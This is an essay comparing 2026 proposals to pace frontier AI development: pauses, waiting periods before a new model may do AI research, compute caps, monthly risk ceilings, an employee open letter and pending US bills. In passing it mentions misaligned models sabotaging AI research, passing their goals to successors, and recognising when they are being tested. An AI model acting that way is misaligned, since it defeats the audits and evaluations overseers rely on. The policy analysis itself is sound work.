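| MIRI | Development of more capable AI, everywhere | Until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely | A coalition of governments led by the United States and China |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development, as soon as possible | During negotiations with China, then many years of slower progress | The US government, then an international agreement |
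| Amodei | The use of each new model to build the next one | 60 to 90 days per model at first | A US agency, with outside evaluators inside the companies |
| Barnett | Nothing | No delay | Nobody |

### From a full stop to full speed

MIRI wants governments to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, track advanced chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. MIRI's researchers accept that this would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead in AI and hurt financial markets. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments might abuse some of their new powers. These losses are small to an organisation that thinks extinction is "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods, but they look much larger to someone who puts the danger at 5 percent. The plan also depends on the United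 States and China, the two countries that compete hardest over AI, agreeing to stop and being able to check on each other.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI development immediately, after which the government would try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argues that the pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

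This position is firmer than the one the AI Futures Project held in the summer. The project was then confident that development should slow down aggressively once AI could fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members thought that starting immediately would be clearly good, while others thought it would make little difference or help slightly.

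Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to lose the benefits of AI. He also believes people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He prefers pacing, which he describes as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have.

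In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht supports the general idea of pacing AI development but complains that nobody knows what it means or how it would work. He compares it to flattening the curve in an epidemic. A government would let AI advance quickly while institutions were coping and slow it down when they weren't. This leaves open who would decide whether institutions are coping.

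Amodei's September essay gave only an outline, in which companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and the United States would then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments. In November he added principles for a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using one internally. Outsiders would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company planned to use it only internally. He also proposed a specific speed limit.

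Barnett would keep AI development at its current pace. He has said he would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk by ten percentage points. At that rate, a five-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about four points. He doesn't think delay would achieve anything like that, so he disagrees with Amodei mostly about whether extra time would make AI safer. MIRI disagrees with Amodei about how much time that would take.

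### Making new models wait

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, which would go on without any human involvement or understanding.

During the wait, the laboratory's researchers keep using the previous model, so how much the wait slows them depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose the speed of research depends entirely on the AI doing it, and AI gets twice as fast at research every year. A laboratory restricted to three-month-old models would then work about 16 percent more slowly than it could with its newest. If AI got twice as fast every three months, the same restriction would halve the laboratory's speed. A waiting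 period therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest.

A waiting period also has a political advantage, because even people who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly can support it. If they are right, it will hardly slow anything down.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far waiting periods would push back two of its milestones. Lifland gives these median estimates.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
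|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures in the top row are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both figures are very uncertain and come from the same forecasting model as the project's other dates.

Even so, they show a large gap between the delay Amodei wants and the delay his speed limit would produce at first. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The project estimates that his waiting period would add less than half a year. The rest would have to come from a longer wait, or from the government blocking models whose safety had fallen behind.

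In the summer the project suggested a much longer lag. Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They would probably release each model to the public before using it to build the next one, which would give society some time to find the released model's faults. A misaligned model would also have no chance for nine months to sabotage AI research or shape its successor's goals. To enforce any such rule, auditors would have to examine what the models were doing and decide which tasks counted as AI research. The project thinks they could learn to do this with practice.

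### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic voluntarily promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later models' capabilities. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan (Parekh, 2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the plan to cost the company much.

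The six-week delay probably achieves less, even though it sounds like the bigger sacrifice. Lifland's team estimates it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime. He suspects this is a slight underestimate.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the 14 days. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of its model before it can no longer stop the AI, and that all progress halts during each wait. The waits would then give everybody 6 × 14 = 84 days of extra life, less than three months. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

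He acknowledges that his arithmetic is generous to Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about four weeks is lower mainly because it allows for the research that continues with older models. Lifland still calls the trial "non-negligible", partly because Anthropic would get practice at running a waiting period. That seems right, because a company that has never tried one will find it much harder to run a 90-day wait in a crisis.

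Häggström's more serious complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. This makes him a supporter of "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it in reply.

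If Anthropic stopped alone, it would delay AI development only briefly, because OpenAI and Google are close behind. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little when one laboratory does, but not nearly as much. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on whether it would persuade governments. A leading company that gave up billions of dollars because it feared killing everyone might persuade them more than another essay would. Nobody knows whether it would, and the company couldn't easily reverse the decision if it didn't. But Anthropic could adopt a wait much longer than 14 days without leaving the industry, and Häggström is right to ask why it hasn't.

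### Limiting computing power for research

A government could restrict how much computing power companies spend on the research instead of which models do it. Under one AI Futures Project proposal, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. In its forecasts, the project treats the rule as leaving about 10 percent, because some safety research would also improve capabilities.

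This would be easier for companies to accept than a complete stop, because they would still earn money from their existing models. But they would have reasons to look for loopholes. A company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, have that firm use it to generate training data, and then buy the data. It could also train on its own customers' conversations. The project would have companies agree to do neither, with auditors and whistleblowers to check that they comply.

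It would also start the safety requirement at only about 5 percent of computing power. If the rules failed and companies used all of that 5 percent to improve their models, little would be lost. Regulators could then fix the rules before raising the requirement to 25 percent.

The main drawback of a fixed percentage is that it adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the project's main concern is the later stages of a takeoff. Waiting periods are better timed because they allow faster progress early on and slow it more later.

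Lifland nevertheless thinks limits on research computing are more promising than Amodei's preferred way of pacing, which is to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An auditor can count the chips a company is using for research, but it is much harder to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities, especially when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

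### A ceiling on monthly risk

Since the purpose of slowing down is to reduce danger, a government could limit the danger directly. In the summer, the AI Futures Project considered this ideal if governments had time to prepare. Several independent assessors with inside access to each company would estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require each company to keep its average below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month.

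A company with a safe design could then move faster than one with a dangerous design. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model instead of merely slowing down.

The ceiling is very high by ordinary standards. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would destroy an aircraft. The project admits that its own figure is "enormously high", but thinks companies might struggle to stay under even that during a fast takeoff.

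A monthly ceiling on risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each ran a constant and independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. A government that slowed AI down without lowering the ceiling could therefore allow more risk overall. The project expects early months to carry less risk than later ones, which would help, but regulators would still need to track the cumulative risk.

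The larger problem is that nobody can measure this risk, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would press the assessors for lower numbers. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on computing power that applied to everyone. Honest experts disagree so widely about the danger that whether a company met a legal limit of 1 percent would depend mostly on who had appointed the assessors. Waiting periods and limits on computing power are cruder, but inspectors could enforce them sooner.

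### What the companies' employees asked for

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories soon after publication, including Amodei and Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. An early tally he quotes found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 percent of those at Google and Google DeepMind. These percentages are approximate because they rely on LinkedIn staff numbers. Few signatures came from Musk's company.

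The signatories didn't share a plan. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who goes by viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Both could sign because they agreed that governments should at least have the option.

Soares thought the wording was still too soft. The letter opens by saying that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers praising a bridge while experts argued over whether its chance of collapse was 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. Anyone responsible for such a bridge would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shares much of this worry but defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many important people to sign.

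Mowshowitz has the better argument about the letter, because the letter was meant to show governments that concern was widespread inside the companies, and it did. But it can't be used to decide how much slower AI development should go, because employees who wanted a slightly longer testing period signed the same request as those who wanted everything to stop.

### What governments have done about speed

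After Amodei's September essay, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's commitments limits how fast a company develops AI.

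That is a fair summary of what the accord did about speed, but audits could still help a later slowdown, because no government can enforce a waiting period without people inside the companies who can see what the models are doing. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire external safety auditors. It also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

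Anthropic's lobbying complicates its position. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The principles Amodei published six weeks later are considerably stronger. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, according to passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Critics can reasonably wait to see whether Anthropic's lobbyists support the draft bill or Amodei's principles.

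The draft in Congress that deals most directly with speed is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs's office, emphasised safety requirements, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

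The discussion draft goes further, with a clause that would let a federal AI testing centre require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight and limit the inputs to model development, presumably including computing power. Hashim and colleagues write that the centre could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

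The draft would allow but not require the centre to set speed limits, and the quoted clause contains no number. A cautious administration could impose a long slowdown, while one that wanted to press ahead could set no limits. This flexibility would let regulators respond to new evidence, but it would also make the pace of AI development depend on who won the next election.

The bill may also come too late. The government would get its emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill before the end of 2026 and the speed limits were among those measures, the limits could first apply in mid-2028. Jaffe and Sherburn's extrapolation, which they admit is naive, gives a median date for superintelligence only a few months later.

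A California bill would act sooner and leave less for a regulator to decide. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, though they advised one of the groups sponsoring it.
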